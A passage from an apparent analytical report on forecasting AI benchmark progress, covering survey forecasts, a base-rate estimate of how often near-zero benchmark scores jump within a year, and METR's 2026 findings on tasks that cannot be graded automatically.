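| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and the organisers then raised the starting scores for SWE-bench Verified to 71.7% and for FrontierMath to 24%.

The FrontierMath forecast, which looks almost perfect, combines answers from before and after the o3 announcement. Epoch AI writes that the median before o3 was around 30% below the eventual result and the median afterwards about 10% too high. These are probably percentage points, which would put the earlier median near 11% and the later one near 51%. Binksmith and colleagues report that o3 passed the earlier median, a forecast for the end of 2025, before 2024 was over. This supports that reading, because a relative shortfall of 30% would put the earlier median at about 28%, above o3's score.

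A group that expected fast progress predicted that scores on a benchmark where models were near zero would reach about 11% in a year. Within weeks, OpenAI reported more than twice that. The group's forecasts were much better on the other four benchmarks, where models already scored well above zero. Forecasters seem able to predict how a rise will continue once it has begun. They may be unable to predict when one will begin, but a single near-zero benchmark is weak evidence for that.

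Respondents' largest miss on those four benchmarks was 20 points, on Cybench. Some thought the benchmark was hard, and many expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores. The survey also listed the best score as 35%, although the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for o1. A safety reviewer who takes the starting score from a public leaderboard could also start too low.

Cotra registered her own forecasts on 13 December 2024, and a year later found that she had overestimated progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath, where scores jumped about a week after her forecast. For 2026 she forecast most benchmarks by converting a predicted index value into a score, a sensible method for tests that models have begun to solve.

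The Forecasting Research Institute runs a larger panel called LEAP, a three-year survey of AI experts, people with strong forecasting records and the general public. *Introducing LEAP* reports early results in which experts expect major effects on society by 2040 but disagree widely about the speed. Answers about 2040 can't show whether the panel would have predicted a jump on one benchmark within a few months.

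### From selected cases to a base rate

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often near-zero benchmark scores rise within a year. The closest thing is a list of large gains in Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance*, which reports that the best systems improved in one year by 48.9 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by 18.8 points on MMMU, a test that combines images and text. It also reports a rise from 4.4% to 71.7% on SWE-bench, although Binksmith and colleagues point out that the 71.7%, from the o3 preview, counted the best of five attempts. The list does not include a count of tests whose scores barely changed.

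The seven tests below have the same problem, because each is here for having jumped.

| Test | Near zero from | Above 20% by | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (language models) | 2020 | Mid-2024 | About 4 years |
| SWE-bench, original tasks | October 2023 | August 2024 | 10 months |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1 to 3 | November 2024 | December 2024 | 6 weeks |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | November 2025 | 8 months |
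| USA Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | March 2025 | About June 2025 | About 3 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | Early 2026 | About 8 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | September 2026 | Under 6 months |

These tests spent a combined total of about seven years near zero and made seven jumps, or about one jump per year spent near zero. If a new test jumped at that constant rate, the chance of a jump within 12 months would be 1 − e^(−1), or 63%. This is probably too high, because including tests that stayed low would add years near zero but no jumps. Adding seven tests that each stayed near zero for a year would lower the chance to 39%, and adding about 59 would lower it to 10%.

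The result also depends heavily on ARC-AGI-1, which accounts for more than half of the waiting time. Most of its plateau came before the other six tests existed. Without it, the same calculation gives 86%. These cases therefore don't provide a base rate that could be used in a safety case. Given these cases, though, a developer who claims that a near-zero score will last a year needs to support the claim with a record of comparable tests that stayed low, or some other reason to expect the score to persist.

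Some tests are still near zero, but most of the recent ones are too new to provide much evidence. In the official run of September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 open conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős. With so few successes, a true success rate of 10% is still plausible. Unlike the problems in the other tests, these had not been solved by any person when the set came out, so a low score can't show that a model is worse than a human expert.

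METR's newest tests include work that no program can grade. METR published its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays MIT Technology Review's account of it. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, but METR's measurements on automatically checkable tasks kept rising exponentially.

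This fits the idea that scores rise fastest where developers can reward correct answers automatically, and it gives some reason to expect slower progress on tasks that need judgement. The olympiad proofs are a reason not to rely on this idea too heavily, since people had to mark them and the scores still rose sharply within months. On METR's design task, the count of useful designs also misses some improvement. Staff rated the best models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".
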